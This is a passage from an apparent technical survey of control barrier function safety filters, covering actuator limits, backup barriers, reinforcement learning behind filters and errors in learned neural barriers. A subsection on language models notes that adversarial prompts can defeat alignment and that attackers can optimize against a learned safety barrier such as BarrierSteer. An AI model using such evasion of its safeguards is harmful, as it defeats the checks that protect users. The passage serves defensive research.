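acceleration ≤ a₁·a₂·h − (a₁ + a₂)·v.

The filter can enforce this condition because it contains the action. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, if the vehicle is 10 meters from the wall and moving toward it at 8 m/s, it must brake at 6 m/s² or more. The designer applies the condition as many times as the relative degree, so three times for a relative degree of 3.

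The vehicle has to start with both h and p at or above zero. If it starts at 20 m/s and 25 meters from the wall, a₁ must be at least 0.8. A vehicle exactly on the speed cap must brake at a₁·v, which is 16 m/s² when a₁ is 0.8 and v is 20 m/s, and few cars can brake that hard.

### Actuators with limits

Suppose a vehicle's brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 25 meters to stop. If a wall is 20 meters away, the distance is still positive, but the vehicle will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even under full braking. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) therefore distinguishes the constraint set, where the vehicle has not collided, from the safe set, where the controller can still prevent a collision. The distance to an obstacle defines only the constraint set unless the controller sets the velocity directly. *Backup Control Barrier Functions*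 (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that direct control of velocity in effect assumes unlimited force.

High-order CBFs don't solve this problem by themselves. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, the constraint requires a vehicle at 10 m/s and 10 meters from the wall to brake at 10 m/s². The brakes can only reach 8 m/s², so the QP has no solution, although the vehicle could stop within 6.25 meters. Lowering a₁ to 0.4 keeps the required braking within 8 m/s² at speeds up to 20 m/s. But a vehicle at 20 m/s must then be at least 50 meters from the wall, twice its stopping distance.

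For this vehicle, a better barrier subtracts the stopping distance:

h = distance left − v²/(2·8).

Full braking holds this h constant, so an allowed action exists whenever h is at least zero. At 10 m/s and 10 meters from the wall, h is 3.75, and with a = 1 the filter requires only 5 m/s² of braking.

General-purpose QP solvers stop according to numerical criteria, so they can fail to return an action even when an allowed one exists. With one barrier and a separate limit on each input, feasibility can be checked directly by setting every input to whichever limit raises h fastest. If the condition still fails, no action within the limits can meet it. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact feasibility test and an algorithm that finds the smallest correction in a known number of steps. If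 the proposed action is within the limits, n inputs need at most n passes. When one input reaches its limit, the algorithm divides the remaining correction among the others.

Some programs clip the QP's output to the actuator limits. This raises no error, and the only symptom is that h falls faster than a·h allows. Anyone using a filter can detect this by logging the action the machine actually carried out and checking the condition against it.

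### Backup barriers

Stopping distance has a simple formula, but most systems have no comparable one. In 2017, Ames and colleagues still described how to design CBFs for limited inputs and high relative degree as an open question. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method that computes the largest possible safe set on a grid of states. Wabersich and colleagues applied it to the pendulum, which has two state variables. The computation took about a minute and gave a larger safe set than their CBF. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Chen and colleagues say the method typically can't handle more than four.

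Backup barriers avoid the grid. The designer supplies a backup controller, such as full braking, and a small backup set in which it can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as standing still. At each update, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the backup controller from the current state over a fixed horizon.
2. It records the smallest slack along the simulated path and checks whether the path ends in the backup set. Together these define h.
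3. It chooses the action closest to the proposed one that lets none of these values fall too fast.

The QP always has a solution while h is at or above zero, because the backup action meets every condition. If the system takes that action now, it stays on the path the filter has just simulated, so no slack along that path decreases. For the braking vehicle with a long enough horizon, this construction gives exactly the stopping-distance barrier.

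The horizon limits what the filter allows. With a horizon of 2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle can stop only from speeds up to 16 m/s. At 17 m/s it is outside the safe set even if the wall is a kilometer away. A weak backup controller also limits what the filter allows. The filter must also compute how the whole simulated path would change with the current state, which takes a lot of computation for complex systems.

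Backup barriers also depend on the simulation being accurate. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tightens the constraints along the simulated path to allow for its difference from the true path.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a backup barrier on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their filter avoids the demanding calculation by blending the pilot's command with the backup maneuver instead of solving a QP. It gives the maneuver more weight as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe set. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. Five flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the deliberate attempts make this a harder test than ordinary flying.

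### Several barriers at once

A system usually has more than one constraint, and the QP can include a condition for each. There may be no action that satisfies all the conditions, even if each can be satisfied on its own. Suppose the vehicle has a wall 1 meter ahead and a truck 1 meter behind, moving toward the wall at 3 m/s. With a = 1 and direct control of speed, the wall condition limits the vehicle to 1 m/s. The truck condition requires it to drive at 2 m/s or more, so that the gap behind it closes no faster than 1 m/s.

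Raising a to 2 resolves the conflict for only about 0.17 seconds. Any speed from 1 to 2 m/s is allowed at first, but the total space shrinks at 3 m/s whatever the vehicle does, so the conflict returns. Tuning a can remove a conflict caused by excessive caution, but not one that arises because no controller could satisfy both constraints for long.

The lasting fix is to design the barriers together. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats several constraints as one CBF with several components. It requires that in every safe state a single action within the actuator limits satisfies all of them, so the QP always has a solution. A designer can also combine the constraints into one function, such as the smallest of their slacks, and use a backup maneuver that respects all of them, as in the F-16 tests.

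If the constraints can still conflict, the designer has to decide in advance which one the system may violate. A common method replaces the less important constraint with a penalty for violating it. *Control Barrier Functions* does this for progress toward a goal and keeps safety as a strict constraint.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a wide, flat screen. Near the screen, the filter removes the part of the robot's velocity that points into the screen. The robot slides along the screen to the point nearest the goal and stays there, because the controller commands only motion into the screen, which the filter removes. With a round obstacle, the robot gets stuck only if it approaches along the exact center line, since any sideways offset grows and carries it around the obstacle.

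*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) analyzes QPs that combine a CBF with a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance to the goal and should keep falling. It shows that these QPs can create unwanted resting points, particularly on the boundary of the unsafe region. Some are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push. This can happen even in a linear system with one convex obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies limit cycles, where the system repeats the same loop forever, and trajectories that move away without bound.

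When a robot gets stuck on the boundary of the safe set, h stays near zero, the correction cancels the proposed action, and the distance to the goal stops falling. Changing the coefficient a doesn't free the robot, because a·h is zero on the boundary for every a. Shifting h only moves the point where the robot gets stuck.

Reis and colleagues propose an extended QP that avoids unwanted resting points on the boundary. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) modifies the QP to remove all unwanted resting points inside the safe set, but on the boundary it removes only those where the action has no immediate effect on h. The robot's resting point at the screen remains, because the robot's velocity changes h directly. For obstacles like the screen, the controller needs a planner to propose a route around them, leaving the filter to correct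 small errors along the way.

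## Training a policy behind a safety filter

A safety filter can correct a policy's actions during training. This prevents violations, but it also hides the consequences of unsafe proposals from the policy. The policy may learn to respect the constraint, or it may keep proposing unsafe actions and depend on the filter to correct them.

Adding the filter only at deployment can make a policy perform poorly or fail. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) point out that a policy trained without a filter may come to rely on unsafe states or actions, and it will not have learned a safe alternative when the filter blocks them.

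### Why corrected actions carry little information

In the earlier example, a drone is 0.5 meters from a wall and a CBF filter limits its approach speed to 0.5 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 0.6, 2 or 20 m/s, the filter outputs 0.5 m/s, so the drone moves the same way and earns the same reward. If the drone has to take a sharp photograph, the best speed might be 0.2 m/s. But when the policy proposes 2 m/s, lowering the proposal to 1.9 m/s doesn't change the reward, so training provides no signal that a slower speed would be better.

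Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A filter that picks the closest safe action removes the signal only in the direction of its correction, so the drone's reward still changes with its speed along the wall. Where two limits on a two-dimensional action meet at a corner, the filter maps a wedge of proposals to that corner, and the signal vanishes in every direction.

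Randomness in the policy can restore some of the signal. If the proposed speeds are normally distributed around 2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, about one in 740 is below 0.5 m/s and can earn a different reward, so learning is possible but slow.

### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

The simplest approach is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm records each proposed action with the reward and next state that the corrected action produced. The algorithm needs no changes, keeps any convergence guarantees it had, and works even if the filter's internals are unknown.

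Many algorithms train a critic that estimates the long-run reward of each action, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, a perfect critic would give the same estimate to all proposed actions that the filter corrects to the same action. In practice, a critic's estimates usually vary across these proposals because it is imperfect, and Markgraf and colleagues note that this variation can even help.

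The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. The critic then scores only safe actions, so it isn't flat. But to adjust the proposal, the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope by the filter's derivative. For the drone, this derivative is zero at every proposal above 0.5 m/s, so the product is zero there too, however accurate the critic is.

Differentiation is harder for random policies, because the filter concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set and the corrected actions no longer have an ordinary density. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved that the gradient can instead use the probability of the original proposal and the value of the corrected action. Markgraf and colleagues show that both approaches produce identical updates for random policies whose critic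 evaluates only states.

The choice therefore matters mainly for deterministic policies. Markgraf and colleagues compared the approaches on four simulated tasks using TD3, a deterministic algorithm. The table shows average returns (higher is better). In the "With charge" columns, the researchers also penalized corrections, and the table gives the best result among the settings they tried.

| Task | Filter in environment | With charge | Filter in policy | With charge |
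|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Stabilizing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, differentiating through the filter was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs failed to converge. With a penalty, it matched or beat the environment approach. However, the comparison favors the last column, which reports the best of eight settings, while the environment approach had only four.

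Differentiating through the filter also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long. Most of the extra time went into differentiating a numerical solver, which a CBF filter with a single constraint doesn't need because it has a closed-form solution. Markgraf and colleagues recommend the environment approach as a strong baseline, especially where a penalty is hard to tune.

Another option is to change how the filter corrects actions. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) rescales all proposals into the safe set. If the drone's proposals range from 0 to 2 m/s and the safe speeds from 0 to 0.5 m/s, dividing by 4 maps each proposal to a different safe speed, so the gradient never vanishes. But rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe. For example, 0.4 m/s becomes 0.1 m/s.

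*FAITH* (2026) trains a network to output the correction directly, because solving for the closest safe action takes a lot of computation when actions have many dimensions. Errors in the network can still make the corrected action unsafe, as the next section discusses.

### Charging for interventions

An intervention penalty lowers the reward whenever the filter changes an action. A common choice is w·|u − u₀|², where u₀ is the proposed action, u is the corrected one and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty is 2.25 when the filter cuts the drone's proposed speed from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. A slightly slower proposal gets a smaller penalty, so training again favors slower proposals.

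Unlike the quadratic penalty from the first section, this penalty doesn't leave the solution beyond the limit. Behind a filter, a proposal beyond the limit gets no more reward than one at the limit, so in a single step any positive penalty weight makes the limit the better proposal.

Over many steps, penalizing proposals that exceed the limit can make the policy too cautious. If the best safe action is on the limit and a stochastic policy centers its proposals there, about half of them exceed the limit and are penalized. The policy can avoid these penalties by keeping its proposals away from the limit, even if it then receives less task reward.

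The results of Markgraf and colleagues show both effects. The table covers the environment approach, with A2C as the random-policy algorithm.

| Task and algorithm | Weight w | Interventions per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 0 | 194 | −49 |
| | 2 | 46 | −43 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 0 | 170 | −177 |
| | 0.5 | 0.5 | −25 |
| | 2 | 39 | −156 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0 | 0.01 | −12 |
| | 2 | 0 | −45 |
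| Obstacles, A2C | 0 | 57 | −19 |
| | 0.1 | 66 | −22 |
| | 1 | 100 | −50 |

On the quadrotor task, penalizing the policy for filter interventions made them less frequent and raised the return. On the pendulum with TD3, the policy hardly needed the filter even without the penalty, so the penalty only reduced its return. On the obstacle task, the penalty increased interventions. An obstacle always lies between the start and the goal in that task, so the best route runs close to unsafe regions. The researchers attribute the poor results partly to the difficulty of balancing safety against task performance.

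When the filter is part of the policy, training can penalize the filter's correction at the current step alone or use a prediction of all future penalties. The current-step penalty moves proposed actions only as far as the boundary of the safe set, while the predictive penalty can move them inside it. The predictive penalty did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks. The current-step penalty did better on the obstacle task, where the best safe actions tend to lie on the boundary.

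### CBF-RL: training with a filter and running without it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train policies that stay safe after the filter is removed. They wanted to avoid a filter at run time because humanoid robots have noisy sensors and limited computing power. During training, a CBF filter corrects each action, and an extra reward term compares the original proposal with the CBF condition. The term is

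−q + exp(−|u − u₀|²/σ²) − 1,

where q is the amount by which the proposal falls short of the condition, or zero if it meets it, and σ is a setting.

The two parts of the term are useful at different proposed speeds. With σ = 0.5, the exponential is almost zero and nearly flat at a proposal of 2 m/s, so it gives little guidance there. The shortfall q is 1.5 at that speed and falls steadily as the proposal slows. Unlike the reward for the drone's movement, the term depends on the proposal, so it still gives a signal when the filter has changed the action.

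Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with its velocity controlled directly. They trained one policy with the filter, one with the reward term, one with both and one with neither, and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
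| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The two policies trained behind the filter looked equally good while it was on. When it was turned off, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with neither safeguard, probably because the latter lost reward each time it hit an obstacle during training and so learned to avoid some of them. The filter prevented these collisions, so the filter-only policy wasn't penalized for proposing unsafe actions.

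The reward term accounts for most of the safety that remained without the filter. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance, but it widened to 91.7% versus 87.6% when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, which suggests that the combination is more robust. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

On this task, even the combined policy failed about seven times as often without the filter, in 7.3% of environments instead of 1.0%.

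The researchers also trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran them on the real robot with no filter and no further training. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 meters high without seeing them. For this task, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. A policy trained without the CBF terms caught its feet on the stairs and stumbled. Yang and colleagues report no failure rates for the real robot, so these tests show that the transfer can work but not how reliable it is.

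### When a filter costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well a policy can perform, despite the reputation filters have for doing so. By the paper's definition, a filter is perfect if it always outputs an action that keeps the system in the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever, and leaves unchanged every action that already does so.

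The proof compares finding the best policy that is always safe with finding the best policy in an environment that includes the filter. Any safe policy earns the same reward in both problems because the filter never changes its actions. Conversely, any policy that runs through the filter behaves like some safe policy. The best achievable returns are therefore equal, so an algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has also found the best safe behavior.

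The result requires that training starts in the safe set, the environment and filter don't change over time, rewards are bounded, and the same filter runs at deployment. Under these conditions, every action during training is also safe, whatever the learning algorithm does.

An ordinary CBF filter usually isn't perfect in this sense. The vehicle from the previous section has a top speed of 2 m/s. If it must travel from 10 meters to 0.1 meters from the wall, a perfect filter lets it drive at full speed and arrive in just under 5 seconds. The condition v ≤ a·h with a = 1 slows it over the last 2 meters, so it needs 7 seconds. With a = 5, it needs about 5.1 seconds. Training can't recover the lost time, because the filter blocks the faster safe actions.

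The theorem concerns the best policy that exists, not whether a gradient method will find it, so action aliasing does not contradict it. A policy can be optimal in the filtered environment without having learned the constraint, so the theorem requires the same filter at deployment.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds per method. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback maneuver, and accepted the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. This filter allowed no violations during training. A second filter used a network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered algorithm.

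Policies trained behind either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. On one task, where the car earns more by circling fast near a wall, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning and raised the final return. It may have done so by keeping the car from spending training time on crashes.

### Training the filter's parameters

The filter can also have trainable parameters. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) train such parameters to free robots that a filter leaves stuck on the boundary of the safe set. They train the gain of a linear controller together with the coefficient a in the CBF condition and a weighting matrix that determines how the filter measures the size of a correction.

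A different weighting matrix can add sideways motion to the filter's correction, which may carry a robot past an obstacle. Changing the parameter a cannot free a stuck robot, so freeing it depends on the gain and the matrix. The function h stays fixed, so the safe set is the same throughout training.

Each training round works as follows:

1. Sample starting positions and simulate the filtered controller from each.
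2. Calculate a cost from the distances to the goal along the way and at the end.
3. Differentiate the cost through the simulation and the filter's closed-form solution.
4. Update the parameters by a method called robust safe gradient flow.

The last step keeps the controller stabilizing, meaning it would reach the goal if there were no obstacles and no filter. The researchers express this requirement as a set of inequalities on the parameters. Each update must keep at least a fixed share of every inequality's slack, just as a CBF limits how fast h can fall. If the starting parameters satisfy the inequalities and the steps are small enough, all later parameters do too. An inaccurate cost gradient doesn't break this guarantee, because the inequalities are known formulas.

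The method worked on three simulated problems in the plane. Inside a disk-shaped safe set, the initial controller had two unwanted resting points, one of them stable, and the researchers observed none after training. With a single round obstacle, a linear controller always has at least one unwanted resting point, but training made it unstable, so the robot moves away from it after a small push. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, training eliminated all three unwanted stable resting points, and every sampled path reached the goal. These tests cover only linear controllers and robots whose velocity responds instantly to commands.

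### Policies that adapt to their filter

If the filter will always be present, a policy can benefit from adapting to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The S2C method first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policies with the filter as part of the environment. The policies are not penalized for interventions or told how the filter works, but learn from experience which tactics it will interrupt.

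Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that train safety and play together. They also tested those four with S2C's filter added only at deployment. The table shows the results for the one-attacker, one-defender version of the game. "Safe" is the share of games in which the robot committed no violation.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe, no filter | Safe, filter added |
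|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalize violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

S2C, which trained and played with its filter, won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 87.9%. Adding the same filter late to the other four methods made three of them safer but reduced the win rates of three. The win rate of the method that ends episodes at a violation fell by 22 percentage points, and the method became no safer. The researchers say these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupted them often.

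S2C's policies were also harder to exploit. In the symmetric version of the game, the opponent that did best against S2C had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. But this opponent came from a fixed pool of trained policies, and one trained specifically to beat S2C might do better. A theorem in the paper shows that perfect filters lead to unexploitable policies, but only against opponents that also play safely.

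Against a human, the S2C robot succeeded in 7 of 10 games as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The best of the other methods succeeded in 5 and 6, respectively. The gap is weak evidence by itself because each role had only ten games, but it agrees with the simulations.

### Checking whether a policy depends on the filter

A practitioner can measure how much a policy relies on its filter by logging each proposed action alongside the executed action. The share of steps on which the two differ is the intervention rate, which should fall during training if the policy is learning the constraint. On the quadrotor task, the rate was still high after training without a penalty for interventions, a clear sign that the policy had not learned the constraint. Exploration noise should be off during this measurement because it can trigger the filter even when the policy's mean action is safe.

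The intervention rate can overstate or understate how unsafe a policy would be without the filter. A drone that always proposes a speed 2% above its limit triggers the filter at every step, but without the filter it would still slow down as it approached the wall. A drone that proposes full speed toward the wall once per flight has a very low intervention rate, but would crash without the filter. The size of the corrections distinguishes these cases, and the largest corrections are more informative than the average.

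An intervention rate near zero also doesn't prove that a policy is good. The pendulum policy trained with the largest penalty needed no interventions, but its return was far lower than without the penalty. The intervention rate is therefore useful only alongside a measure of task performance.

The most direct way to test whether a policy has learned the constraint is to run the same scenarios in simulation with the filter off. In the CBF-RL experiment, success rates with the filter on did not show which policy depended on it. The scenarios should include commands and starting points that push the system toward the boundary, since a policy that never gets near the boundary will pass whether or not it has learned the constraint.

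A poor result doesn't rule out using the policy with its filter, but it shows how much harm a filter failure could do. If the filter were out of action in one run in 100, then at the CBF-RL success rates, the policy trained with only the filter would fail during these outages about 6 times per 1,000 runs. The policy also trained with the barrier reward would fail during them less than once per 1,000 runs.

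## What goes wrong when the barrier is learned, and how to check it

A safety filter can also fail while it is running if its barrier is wrong. An engineer can write the barrier h as a formula for a vehicle approaching a wall, but for systems with more variables and less regular hazards, researchers often train a neural network to serve as h and call it a neural CBF. The filter then enforces the boundary the network learned, even where that boundary is wrong.

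### Training a neural barrier

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train their networks in two phases. The first uses sampled states with a safe or unsafe label, and the second adds the CBF condition on the rate of change of h. If [z]₊ stands for z when z is positive and zero otherwise, the loss is roughly the sum of three averages:

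- [m − h]₊ over the safe states
- [h + m]₊ over the unsafe states
- [−(R + a·h)]₊ over the safe states

Here m is a small margin and R is the highest rate of change of h that any available action can produce. The actual loss smooths and weights these terms. It also adds a second penalty for the unsafe states with the highest h, which a filter would be most likely to allow.

The labels can conflict with the rate condition. The earlier vehicle, with brakes limited to 8 m/s², cannot avoid a crash when it is 20 meters from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. A valid barrier must be negative there, but a label based on the constraint alone marks the state as safe because no collision has happened yet. Training then has to compromise between the label term and the rate-condition term according to their weights in the loss.

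*VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) gets its labels from a search instead. For each sampled state, a program tries sequences of extreme actions, such as full braking and full throttle, and records the smallest slack along the best sequence. If the search skips some sequences, the label can only be too low, which is cautious, but if it doesn't look far enough ahead, the label can be too high. For example, one second of full braking leaves the vehicle 4 meters from the wall, so a one-second search would give the state a slack of 4 meters even though a crash is unavoidable.

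The search labels also help prevent the network from learning a useless barrier. Derajić and colleagues train the network on an equation that the ideal barrier satisfies, but a network that outputs the same low number everywhere also satisfies it, and then no state counts as safe. On 15 simulated systems, their method found large safe sets, while networks trained without labels, or with labels from a different search, were too cautious or failed completely.

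A low loss does not show that a barrier is valid. As *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out, penalizing violations at sampled states does not by itself make a network a certificate, because the condition has to hold at every state in the safe set. Suppose the condition fails in a region that spans a tenth of the range of each of six state variables, and so fills a millionth of the total volume. A million random samples have a 37% chance of missing that region entirely, and a single bad sample among a million barely changes the average loss.

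### How an error becomes a violation

Suppose the network's estimate of h exceeds the true value by 0.05. If a policy pushes the system to the estimated boundary, where the estimate is zero, the true h is −0.05 and the system is outside the safe set. How far outside depends on the units of h. If h is a distance in meters, the overshoot is 5 cm, but if h changes by only 0.1 per meter, the overshoot is half a meter. The output of a network trained to classify states has no natural unit, so its error must be converted into a distance to show how far outside the safe set the system could be.

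With a logarithmic barrier, overestimating the limit causes a violation only once the optimization pressure is high enough, so a test at low pressure would not reveal the error. In the machine problem with μ = 0.1, the barrier keeps the machine 0.1/r below its estimated limit. If that estimate is 0.05 too high, the machine runs 0.05 below its true limit at r = 1, exactly at it at r = 2, and 0.04 above it at r = 10.

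Optimization also selects for errors. Suppose the estimate's errors at different points on the boundary are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. A system that reaches a random point on the boundary is as likely to stop short as to overshoot, but an optimizer that can choose among the points goes where the estimate is most permissive, so it usually overshoots.

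| Boundary points to choose from | Average error at the most permissive point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.162 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.243 |

In practice the points also differ in other ways that affect the objective. Suppose there are 100 points, these other differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each unit of overshoot adds r to the objective. The average error at the best-scoring point is then 0.030 at r = 0.25, 0.089 at r = 1 and 0.122 at r = 4. A larger r therefore leads the optimizer to the barrier's mistakes more reliably.

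A margin based on typical errors gives little protection against this. A margin of 0.082 covers the error at 95% of points, but among 100 points with independent errors, at least one has a larger error 99.4% of the time. The table is also calculated for independent errors. Errors at neighboring points are usually similar, so 100 points close together are equivalent to a smaller number of independent points. But in a system with many variables, the boundary can contain a very large number of points far enough apart for their errors to differ.

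These errors do not average out as measurement noise does, because the network's output is wrong in the same way every time it evaluates the same state. A policy trained with a learned filter can therefore find a state where the filter wrongly allows an unsafe action and return to it in every episode.

### Errors in value, slope, model and coverage

The errors above are in the value of h, but a filter also uses the slope of h, and a network's slope can be poor even when its values are accurate. Suppose the true h is the distance to a wall in meters, and the network has learned h + 0.01·sin(100h). The value is never off by more than 1 cm, but the slope varies between 0 and 2. At 3.1 cm from the wall, the slope is zero, so the filter computes that h isn't changing, whatever the speed, and allows any speed. The true barrier with a = 1 would allow 0.031 m/s. A vehicle driving toward the wall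 at 2 m/s for one 0.05-second control step would end up 6.9 cm past it.

Even a perfectly trained network is wrong if the dynamics model has an error. Suppose the barrier is based on a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², but the real brakes are 10% weaker. At 20 m/s, the barrier lets the vehicle get as close as 25 meters to the wall before full braking. The vehicle then hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

Networks are also unreliable in states unlike their training data. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the function the network computes is made of linear pieces. Suppose such a network has learned a vehicle's stopping distance for speeds up to 20 m/s, and the last linear piece is exact at 15 and 20 m/s. If that piece continues to 30 m/s, it gives a stopping distance of 46.9 meters, but the true distance is 56.3 meters because stopping distance grows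 with the square of speed.

Changing the number of robots can also create unfamiliar states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* describes methods that train one barrier network and reuse it for every robot in a group. One of them, GCBF+, has a proof that a function meeting its conditions keeps any number of robots safe. But nobody verified that the trained networks meet such conditions, so the evidence that they transfer is experimental.

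In policy training, the critic that estimates long-run cost has the same weakness. Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true expected cost of 27, the limit is 25, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will be 23.9 on average, so an algorithm that picks that candidate will tend to choose a policy that appears to meet the limit but exceeds it. In the C-TRPO experiment with added noise, described earlier, random critic errors increased violations over a whole training run but barely changed the reward.

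### Learned limits on language models

Developers of language models rarely have a formula for harm, so they train models to estimate it. Safe RLHF (2023) used one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and adjusted a multiplier to keep the average estimated harm within a limit. The log-barrier method ZO-LBPG, covered earlier, replaced the multiplier with a barrier based on people's judgments. Both methods change the model during training. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *BarrierSteer* that adversarial prompts can still make aligned models produce harmful output, which is a reason to add a filter during text generation.

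A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a filter can act on each token. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a CBF filter that removes undesirable words from the model's options to keep the text within a toxicity threshold. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) filters tokens by a learned estimate of how safe the response will be. The paper proves that this filtering raises expected safety and limits how often the filter intervenes needlessly. On several datasets, the filtered responses also stayed closer to the original model's than those of any competing method. The safety guarantee holds only on average, so individual responses can still be harmful.

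BarrierSteer acts on the model's hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next token. Tran and colleagues collect hidden states from safe and unsafe responses and train a network b to be positive on the safe ones and negative on the unsafe ones. If b is negative after a new token, the method replaces the latest change in the hidden state with the closest change that satisfies a CBF condition. A formula gives this replacement, so the method needs no optimizer at each token.

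A setting α controls the strength of the correction. Suppose b has a slope of 1 and falls from −0.5 to −0.6. With α = 1, the correction moves the hidden state to b = 0.1, inside the learned safe set. With α = 0.1, it moves the state only to b = −0.44, so the next token still depends on a state that the network classifies as unsafe. A higher α returns the state to the safe set faster but disturbs the model's text more.

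Tran and colleagues tested the method on four model families against ten kinds of attack. They report that it substantially reduced successful attacks while preserving scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Steering was 58 to 79 times faster than with the closest earlier method, SaP, which uses linear barriers.

The paper states that its theoretical guarantees hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended meaning of "safe". The labels make that uncertain, because every token in an unsafe response is labeled unsafe. If 20 tokens in a 200-token response are harmful, the other 180 get the same label. Those labels can be correct, since the hidden state also reflects the user's request, but the network still has to learn what made the response unsafe. Attackers can also optimize against the barrier, so good results against ten known attacks do not limit how well an attack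 designed to exploit errors in b would do.

### Tightening by a bound on the error

The simplest protection is constraint tightening. If the learned estimate of h is never more than 0.05 too high, a filter that keeps the estimate at or above 0.05 keeps the true h at or above zero. The filter still needs an available action at every point on the new boundary, so the designer has to check the rate condition there too.

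A trustworthy bound is harder to find. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that start simulations from states where the learned h is at least some threshold δ and count violations over a fixed period. These methods give an upper limit on the violation rate and the probability β that the limit is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. If N independent simulations contain no violations, the limit is about log(1/β)/N. With 10,000 simulations and β = 0.001, the limit is about 0.07%.

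This limit applies only to the distribution that the starting states came from. If a policy steers toward the most permissive part of the boundary, it may spend most of its time in states that the test almost never sampled. Anyone who uses simulations to choose δ needs new ones to test it, because the chosen threshold may have done well in the first set by chance.

Derajić and colleagues have no bound on their network's error, so they emphasize testing after training. They draw about half of the test states from inside the predicted safe set and half from outside, then simulate the system from each state. If the set is small, uniform sampling would place few tests inside it. Simulations that start inside the set and end in a violation show where the barrier is unsafe.

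A worst-case bound covers every state but requires more computation. The *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes checking the CBF condition at individual points and limiting how fast the network can change between them. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at each point and its value changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, measured by the variable that changes most. Each check then covers a box extending 0.01 from the point in both directions along each axis. If every variable ranges from 0 to 1, two variables require 2,500 checks and six require about 16 billion.

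### Searching for counterexamples and retraining

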